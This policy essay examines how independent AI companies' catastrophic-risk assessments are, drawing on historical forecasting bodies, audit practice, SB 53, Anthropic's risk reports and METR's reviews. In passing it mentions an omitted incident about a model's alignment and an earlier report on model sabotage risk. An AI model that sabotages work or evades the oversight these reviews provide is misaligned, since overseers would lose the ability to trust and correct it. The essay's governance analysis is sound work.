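That August, Congress created the Department of Energy and, inside it, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects energy statistics and publishes long-range forecasts. The law lets the head of the EIA publish them without the approval of any other federal official, and no Gosplan chairman had a comparable power. Other officials can criticize an EIA forecast, but they have no legal right to change it before publication.

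The agency has still made large mistakes. In 2005 it expected American imports of liquefied natural gas to rise steeply over the next twenty years. Shale drilling then greatly increased American gas production, and by 2023 the United States was the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas. There is no sign that anyone had pressured the forecasters.

The law protects the contents of the EIA's reports better than it protects the people who write them. The president nominates the agency's head, and Congress sets its budget. In the spring of 2025, more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees left during the Trump administration's staff cuts, and the agency cancelled that year's *International Energy Outlook*. Similarly, after Hungary's fiscal council criticised the government's budget plans in 2010, the government cut off the council's funding and its staff lost their jobs.

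An AI company could copy the American rule by letting its head of risk assessment publish without the chief executive's consent. Anthropic's policy requires that consent. A company that adopted the rule would also have to protect the assessors' budget.

### Government evaluators inside companies

Congress is considering a stronger form of outside control. In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and one of the Democrats, Sara Jacobs, argued that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that, under the draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally.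 Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent organisations.

Evaluators inside a company would not have to wait for its reports. They could see what its staff had tested and what the staff had decided not to test.

The Soviet Union tried something similar with manufactured goods. The armed forces had long kept their own officers in arms factories to reject defective weapons, and in January 1987 Gorbachev extended the idea to about 1,500 civilian enterprises. The inspectors worked for a separate state committee, so factory managers had no power over their careers. They rejected so much that factories missed their plans and workers lost bonuses. There were protests, and over the next two years or so the government let the scheme fade. The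 inspectors had done what Gorbachev asked, but he also wanted the factories to meet their output targets. An American administration could face the same conflict if government evaluators stopped the release of the country's leading model during a race with China.

Evaluators who are independent of an AI company can still depend on politicians with their own hopes for it. There are already questions about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff, who are supposed to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone has changed a finding, and a government has good reasons to want early news of a dangerous model.

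The value of any of these powers would depend on staffing. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal under which the testing centre would have to evaluate every leading model before release but could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a government could weaken the check by leaving posts unfilled. The institute also pointed out that there are only about five leading developers, so government evaluators might be quicker and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch.

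Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Major models have been appearing roughly every 110 days, so about five more would be released before most of the measures took effect.

### Internal audit

Companies can also have some employees write an assessment and others check it. Gosplan was similarly separate from the ministries, but it was not independent of Stalin.

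Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose borrowing an arrangement that banks and listed companies have used for decades. An internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work, and its head reports to the board instead of to the managers it audits. The board approves the head's plan for what to examine over the coming months. Under the audit profession's own standards, the board also approves the team's budget and decides who is appointed as its head and whether to remove them. Without those two powers, reporting to the board would do little to protect the team's independence, because a chief executive who disliked a finding could later cut the team's budget or replace its head.

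The auditors could examine the models themselves, for instance by checking whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it is supposed to. They could also examine the systems around the models, such as access controls, logs and filters, or how the company makes decisions, including who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. Gomez and colleagues expect checks on models to give the most direct evidence of danger, but also to cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Checks on decision-making are cheaper and stay current longer, but a company could pass them all even if nobody had tested its model properly.

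Anthropic's mistakes in 2026 show where auditors might help. Its filters against biological weapons missed contractors' conversations for eleven months. An auditor who had a list of every route into the model and checked each for a working filter would have had a good chance of finding the gap. The flawed staff survey is a harder case. An auditor could have insisted that the company settle the questions and counting rules before anyone saw the answers, which would have prevented the one-sided follow-up that METR criticised. But only somebody who understood the research would have noticed that "unlikely" covered everything from 1 to 49 per cent.

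Auditors can also certify that a company followed a procedure without making its forecast more accurate, much as officials certified Kushnirsky's failed network-planning experiment. Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review about once a year. Under its policy, the review will check whether the company has kept to the policy's main procedures, not what results they produced.

A board is not entirely neutral either, because directors answer for the company's success. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving firms run by their founders. Annual audits would also be too slow, since an auditor would see about one major release in three before the next replaced it. More frequent audits would solve this but would take up more of the researchers' time.

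The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, gives internal audit some support. Its eighth commitment requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether the company manages its most serious risks adequately, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. The company chooses the assessor, so an internal audit team would qualify, and an outside firm might too.

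### Who chooses a reviewer, and who can demand one?

How independent the outside reviewers of a company's risk report are depends on how the review is arranged. Anthropic selects its reviewers in consultation with its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. They should also not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies. Read literally, that wording would allow a firm that earns 90 per cent of its income from AI companies.

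The policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers capable of automating or dramatically speeding up AI research, and the published version omits so much that an outside researcher could not properly judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar".

The condition for requiring an outside review is also odd. The most important mistake for a reviewer to catch is a finding that a model has not crossed the threshold when it has, but the policy doesn't require a review when the company makes that mistake.

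Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has partly closed this gap by letting the Trust request an external review of all or part of any risk report. The Trust does not have to agree with the company's view of the model first. It is unclear whether the Trust has ever used this power. Anthropic's log of policy changes mentions no request, but the log is meant to record rule changes, and a review the Trust requested may be private. METR's review of the February report is not an example, because that report came out two months before the rule. The power could make Anthropic's report writers more careful even if the Trust never uses it, as long as they think it might.

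The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for its most serious risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already shown to be acceptable. Signatories are also exempt if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified, though they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Companies may often need this second exemption because few qualified evaluators are available.

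### What a reviewer sees

Anthropic's reviewers receive the full report, except for anything the company must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic must send it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report and any plans for releasing models. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would give the reviewers a better chance of changing a decision.

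A reviewer can see the whole report without seeing how the company got its figures. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research who posts under his first name, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Outsiders generate facts when they test a model or try to break into a company's computers, but a reviewer who reads a risk report mostly judges whether its conclusions follow from facts the company supplied. Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the relevant facts during the most dangerous period.

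METR learned from Anthropic that an answer was missing from the staff survey. If Anthropic had not disclosed this, even a careful reader of the report might never have known. Soviet forecasters depended on the Central Statistical Administration for information in the same way.

A reviewer who has seen confidential evidence may be able to publish only the conclusion it supports. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean that it is dishonest. It can be the only way to use commercial secrets, but the public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Anthropic at least lets its reviewers say publicly whether they think it has withheld too much, and otherwise bars them only from disclosing confidential information.

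### Who pays

The strongest evidence on payment comes from pollution audits rather than forecasts. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment on 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when about 59 per cent did. Under the new one, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit.

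The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to payment. Smoke is also much easier to remeasure than the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. The result is still striking because the auditors came from the same profession and measured the same kinds of plant. The experiment also avoids the weakness of the research on fiscal councils, since the factories did not choose which system they were under.

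Current proposals for AI are mostly closer to the old Gujarat system. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would stop a company from directly buying a favourable answer. But an evaluator that earns $2 million a year from one client and hopes to keep it for five years could still lose the last four years' fees, worth $8 million, by writing a harsh report in the first. The draft does guard against silence by requiring evaluators who find an imminent risk of the kinds it lists to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

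Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, and his colleagues have considered this problem more carefully in *Frontier AI auditing*. They want auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, limit how much they depend on any client, and wait before moving between an auditing firm and an AI company. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the books of Enron, a large client that turned out to be a fraud. *Frontier AI auditing* grades audits by how much confidence readers can place in them, and recommends the lowest grade as a starting point for all leading developers.

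A commenter on Buck's post also made the comparison with Enron and suggested that AI evaluators would have to choose between their access and their integrity. Buck agreed that the tension was worrying but said Redwood Research could survive losing its official relationships with the companies. An evaluator whose main work is testing unreleased models has less freedom, since a company can end that work by not inviting it back. Evaluators could respond by giving bad marks to companies that refuse access. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies, gave Google a low mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some staff at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. If evaluators instead scored companies only on a best guess about what they hadn't disclosed, a company could get a better score by hiding its problems.

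### Expertise, security and a real crisis

Independent assessors need to know as much as the people they are checking, and most people with that knowledge work for AI companies or would like to. The shortage of independent experts is about to become more obvious. In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract, whatever the auditor later finds. With all six looking for auditors in the same four weeks, they may take whoever is available.

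Letting more people in also creates a security risk, because an outsider who can inspect a model closely enough to judge it may be able to leak or steal valuable secrets, or become a target for spies who want to. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long it lasts, or having them work in a secure room from which they cannot take data. They think a mixed team might work best, with an employee in charge and outside specialists for particular jobs. This protects secrets better than handing everything to an outside firm, but gives up some independence. Security is a reasonable concern, but a company can also use it as an excuse to turn away almost any reviewer.

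Few assessors have been tested under the strongest pressure to give a favorable forecast. Beetsma and colleagues note that the newer fiscal councils had not yet been through a full-blown crisis, when a government has the most reason to suppress an unfavorable one. External review of AI risk reports is newer still, and Anthropic describes its own version as an experiment. In the first prominent trial of that version, METR objected to the company's reasoning but agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without delaying a product. No reviewer has yet publicly told an AI company that a model it was about to sell was too dangerous to release.

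## Do publication, scoring and protected dissent help?

An AI company can publish its risk assessments, compare them with what later happens, and protect employees who disagree with them, even if no outsider reviews them. These safeguards apply to the assessment and the people who write it, so a government office or an outside auditor could use them too. Central banks, weather services and intelligence agencies have tried them for decades, with mixed results.

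### Publication and candour

The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee had taped its meetings for years to help staff write minutes, but most members thought that nobody kept a full record. In October 1993 they learned that typed transcripts had survived, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Economists could then compare how members talked before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

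In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of the meetings of its interest-rate committee, the FOMC. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found that newer members conformed more. But these members came better prepared, cited more figures and had more influence on the discussion, so Hansen, McMahon and Prat thought publication had helped on balance.

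Assessors whose risk report will be published probably check their numbers more carefully, but they probably also leave out the sentence admitting that two of them think the rating is wrong. Publication therefore works best against changes made after the assessors have finished, because readers can compare versions. It does little about self-censorship and may increase it.

METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, each with an appendix listing the differences. Readers can therefore check whether the reviewers softened their criticism between versions.

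Publication also helps only with what a company chooses to include. thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how many alarming facts Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in August, but added that this assumes the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### Redactions and the fuller version

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies finished a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter version a few days later. In the secret text, the State Department's analysts wrote that the evidence did not show Iraq rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. Energy Department specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. The public text kept only a remark that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and dropped cautious phrases such as "we judge". The dissenters were right. The Senate's intelligence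 committee compared the two versions in 2004, a year after the invasion.

The Iraqi case is useful because the editors removed doubts along with secrets, and readers of the public version could not have known this. Historians look for the same kind of gap between secret and published Soviet forecasts.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a minimum standard by requiring the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They may cut text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as secrecy allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, so it will exist if investigators demand it, but outsiders have no right to read it.

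The law is weaker on models that a company uses only internally. Amendments removed assessments of these models from the publication rules, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the state keeps them confidential. Like the volumes of the Comprehensive Programme, the summaries reach officials but not the engineers elsewhere who might notice a mistake.

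SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. The penalty applies to large developers, which have revenues above $500 million a year, so one fine would cost them less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

Anthropic's own rules go further in some ways. The company marks every cut in the public version of a risk report and tries to give a brief reason. It has also asked an internal Stress-Testing Team and some outside reviewers to comment on whether its cuts were appropriate. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to the full text. Now Anthropic promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with few cuts. That is still a lot of people who could notice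 a misleading omission, although they all work for the company.

METR (2025), an outside reviewer, also read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see, so readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

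For its August 2026 report, Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft with access to internal messages and code. According to The Next Web, the model wrote in its critique that Anthropic had cut an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and could have published a less detailed account instead. A model is a doubtful judge of a report on its own dangers, as it also wrote, but Anthropic printed the objection, so readers learned of an omission they would otherwise have missed.

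OpenAI keeps more control over what its outside testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints parts of its contracts, which require testers to get written approval before publishing findings about an unreleased model. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. METR has said that it did not change its conclusions or tone after such a check. Even so, OpenAI could use a general right of approval to block an embarrassing finding. A narrower clause could let the company cut only listed kinds of secrets and require the tester to mark each cut.

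### Scoring predictions

American weather forecasters have given the public percentage chances of rain since the 1960s, and they can check each forecast against the weather within a day or so. By the 1970s, rain fell on roughly 30 per cent of the occasions when they had put the chance at 30 per cent.

Anthropic's ratings, such as "very low", cannot be checked in this way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that established safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. Assessors could be scored only if they wrote down dated predictions, each with a percentage and a clear test of whether it came true.

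The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose two assessors each forecast fifty events for the coming year, such as "outside testers will get past this filter within a week". One gives every event a 3 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent. Five of the fifty occur.

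| Forecast | Five events that occurred | 45 that did not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 5 × 0.97² = 4.70 | 45 × 0.03² = 0.04 | 0.0949 |
| 10 per cent | 5 × 0.90² = 4.05 | 45 × 0.10² = 0.45 | 0.0900 |

The second assessor scores better, but by so little that a manager might ignore the difference. The number of events that occurred is more informative. If each event really had a 3 per cent chance and they were independent, five or more would occur less than once in fifty such years. But if several of them depended on the same weak filter, they could easily happen together, and the first assessor might just have been unlucky.

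Neither assessor showed any ability to tell which events would happen. A third assessor who gave a probability of 60 per cent to each of the five events that occurred and 5 per cent to each of the others would score 0.018.

Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled scores of 0.146 for "superforecasters", the small group who do best in forecasting tournaments, and 0.195 for regular participants. Both are worse than the scores in the table, but only because the table covers events that seldom happen, which are easy to score well on. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament on AI progress in 2018 and 2019 that also had an average score of 0.146, based on 2,700 predictions, with many questions still unresolved. A company that chose its own questions could improve its score by choosing easy ones, so somebody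 else should choose them.

### Why catastrophes cannot be scored

Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 99 per cent on the first estimate and 90 per cent on the second. Ten such years would therefore favour the first estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Yet the second estimate is ten times as high and might justify stopping a release.

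Assessors can instead be scored on events that are more common and would probably come before a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Anthropic's assessors could forecast when a model will score 85 per cent on the company's test of research ability, or how many gaps the company will find in its safety filters over the next six months. They could also forecast how many critical safety incidents California will count. The state must publish a yearly summary of those incidents from 2027, so the result would come from outside the company.

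If events that the assessors rated at 3 per cent happened 10 per cent of the time, readers should also distrust the assessors' "very low" ratings. This assumes that people make similar mistakes about filters and catastrophes, which is plausible but unproven.

Scoring has already shown that forecasters often underestimate AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how well models would do on standard tests. Both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low, and they had considered the actual result on a mathematics test very unlikely. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did better, as did Steinhardt. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

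An AI company that underestimates its next model may therefore be making an honest mistake, since superforecasters with no product to sell made the same one. To tell whether pressure distorted the company's forecasts, somebody would have to compare them with outsiders' forecasts on the same questions.

Organisers have tried other ways to reward forecasts about the distant future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and experts debated 59 questions about threats to humanity. The organisers gave prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This allows scoring without a long wait, but it rewards guessing the consensus, much as Prendergast's employees guess what their manager thinks.

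Companies could copy a simpler practice from the US Energy Information Administration, which regularly publishes tables of its old forecasts beside the actual results, including forecasts that were badly wrong. Gosplan could have done the same for its fifteen-year figures.

### Correcting for past optimism

People who plan a project usually estimate its cost by adding up the parts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view and recommended checking it against an outside view. In reference-class forecasting, a planner finds how far the costs of similar past projects exceeded their estimates and adjusts the new estimate to match.

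The British Treasury made a version of this compulsory. In 2002 the consultants Mott MacDonald studied 50 large public projects and found that they had cost, on average, 47 per cent more than estimated. The Treasury then told departments to add an allowance for optimism of up to 44 per cent for ordinary civil engineering, such as a standard road, and up to 66 per cent for unusual work. An unusual tunnel estimated at £100 million would start at £166 million. Planners could reduce the allowance as they showed they had dealt with particular risks.

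Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with the usual forecasting techniques on records of real projects and found that it predicted both cost and duration best. Its record in government is less impressive. In 2013, a decade after the allowances came in, Britain's National Audit Office still called over-optimism a persistent problem. That year the government set a budget of about £50 billion for the High Speed 2 railway, including more than £14 billion for contingencies. By 2020 the possible cost had risen to £106 billion, according to an official review, though inflation explained part of the increase.

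Planners who know the Treasury will add 66 per cent to their estimate can lower it beforehand, so the correction works only if they do not.

A more basic problem for AI is that there are few past cases to compare it with, so the estimated risk depends largely on which cases the assessor chooses. A company might choose its earlier model releases, none of which caused a catastrophe, while a critic might choose accidents at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

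The method is more promising for smaller questions. Anthropic has judged that one of the four ratings in its February report was too favourable even for the models it had then. Four ratings are a tiny sample, but that error rate is still a better guide to the next report than assuming it will contain no errors. Anthropic reasoned similarly after discovering that its biological-weapons filters had missed contractors' conversations, concluding that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

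### Recorded dissent and duplicate teams

The State Department's objection on Iraq survived because American intelligence agencies let a dissenting agency put its view in the text under its own name. When the invasion force found no nuclear programme, readers could see that the department had been right and what its reasons were. A signed minority opinion also makes it harder for a superior to claim later that nobody warned him.

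Anthropic's reports would have benefited from minority notes. In February, five of the 16 staff surveyed initially gave an answer that did not fit the published conclusion. A minority note could have recorded their original answers and their reasons for changing them. In August, according to the Claude critique, senior people argued for and against raising the rating for misalignment. Readers learned that they had disagreed, but would have learned more from each side's probabilities.

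In laboratory experiments, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups thought of more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when one was playing devil's advocate. A manager might still prefer to appoint a devil's advocate, because the role carries less risk for the person who takes it. Real dissenters need protection because they face more risk for saying what they believe.

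A second team can help when nobody dares to be the lone objector. Both teams receive the same evidence, and each writes its own assessment before seeing the other's. If one arrives at 1 per cent and the other at 8 per cent, the decision maker learns how much the answer depends on judgment. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team is less independent than a second team of this kind because it reviews a draft that already contains a conclusion.

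A second team's findings depend heavily on who chooses its members. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outsiders known as Team B reassess Soviet military strength using the agency's secret evidence. The organisers picked people known to think the agency was too relaxed about the Soviet threat, and Team B reported a much greater one. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. Drawing members by lot from qualified staff would avoid this kind of selection, but two teams under the same chief executive could still both want to please that person.

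### Whistleblower protection in law and in company policy

SB 53 protects some employees who take a warning elsewhere when they cannot get it into the report. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or is breaking the act. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

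Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers see the reports each quarter, except for anyone accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that their warning contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These rules cover only some of the pressures on a forecaster. An assessor who thinks a "very low" risk should be "low" might struggle to call the difference a specific danger. She would have a stronger case if she thought the company's published statement was misleading, since a misleading statement breaks the act. The rules would not cover an economist who believed the company was holding back findings on job losses, as former OpenAI staff have alleged. They also exclude contractors, whom the legislature removed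 from the bill. Employees outside the protected group can still use an older California law, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, and an optimistic forecast is usually legal.

Company policies fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute used public documents and a survey to assess nine companies' policies on 29 criteria for its 2026 AI Safety Index, giving scores out of ten. The table gives the four highest overall scores and three of the criteria.

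| Company | Overall | Reporting suppressed safety results or deception | Going to the media as a last resort | Monitoring for later retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 5.6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The other five companies scored 1 or less overall. The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a missing rule. In the survey, one company said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators.

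Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its scaling policy, and its board gets a quarterly update. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. At least one board member receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The scaling policy has no such provision for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the risk reports together with that officer.

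### Do protected employees still suffer?

Many employees who report misconduct say they suffer retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases where an employee came forward by name, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. These were prominent scandals, so the rate for ordinary complaints may be lower. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, 44 per cent of employees who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79 per cent said so in 2020. The way the survey was done probably explains part of that increase.

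Legal protection often fails in practice. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed a law in 2002 to protect employees who reported fraud at listed companies. Its burden of proof was much the same as SB 53's. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) found that in the law's first three years, the federal agency handling complaints decided for the employee in only 3.6 per cent of cases. The agency rejected many complaints because the employee or the complaint fell outside the law's narrow terms. SB 53 also has narrow terms, but its cases go to court, where a judge can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The judge must also consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence.

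Retaliation can also come long after a complaint, for example as a poor performance review a year later. All nine companies scored zero for monitoring retaliation for at least twelve months. The institute lists several recent disputes at Google, Meta and OpenAI, but none is a clear case of a company punishing someone for a gloomy risk assessment. They concern matters such as military contracts, workplace conduct and a former Meta director's memoir, and a British judge dismissed one of the claims against Google.

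Financial rewards may do more than legal protection to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, where American law often gives them a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. SB 53 offers no reward. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports under the act, but the law does not require it to include what happened to the employees who made the reports.
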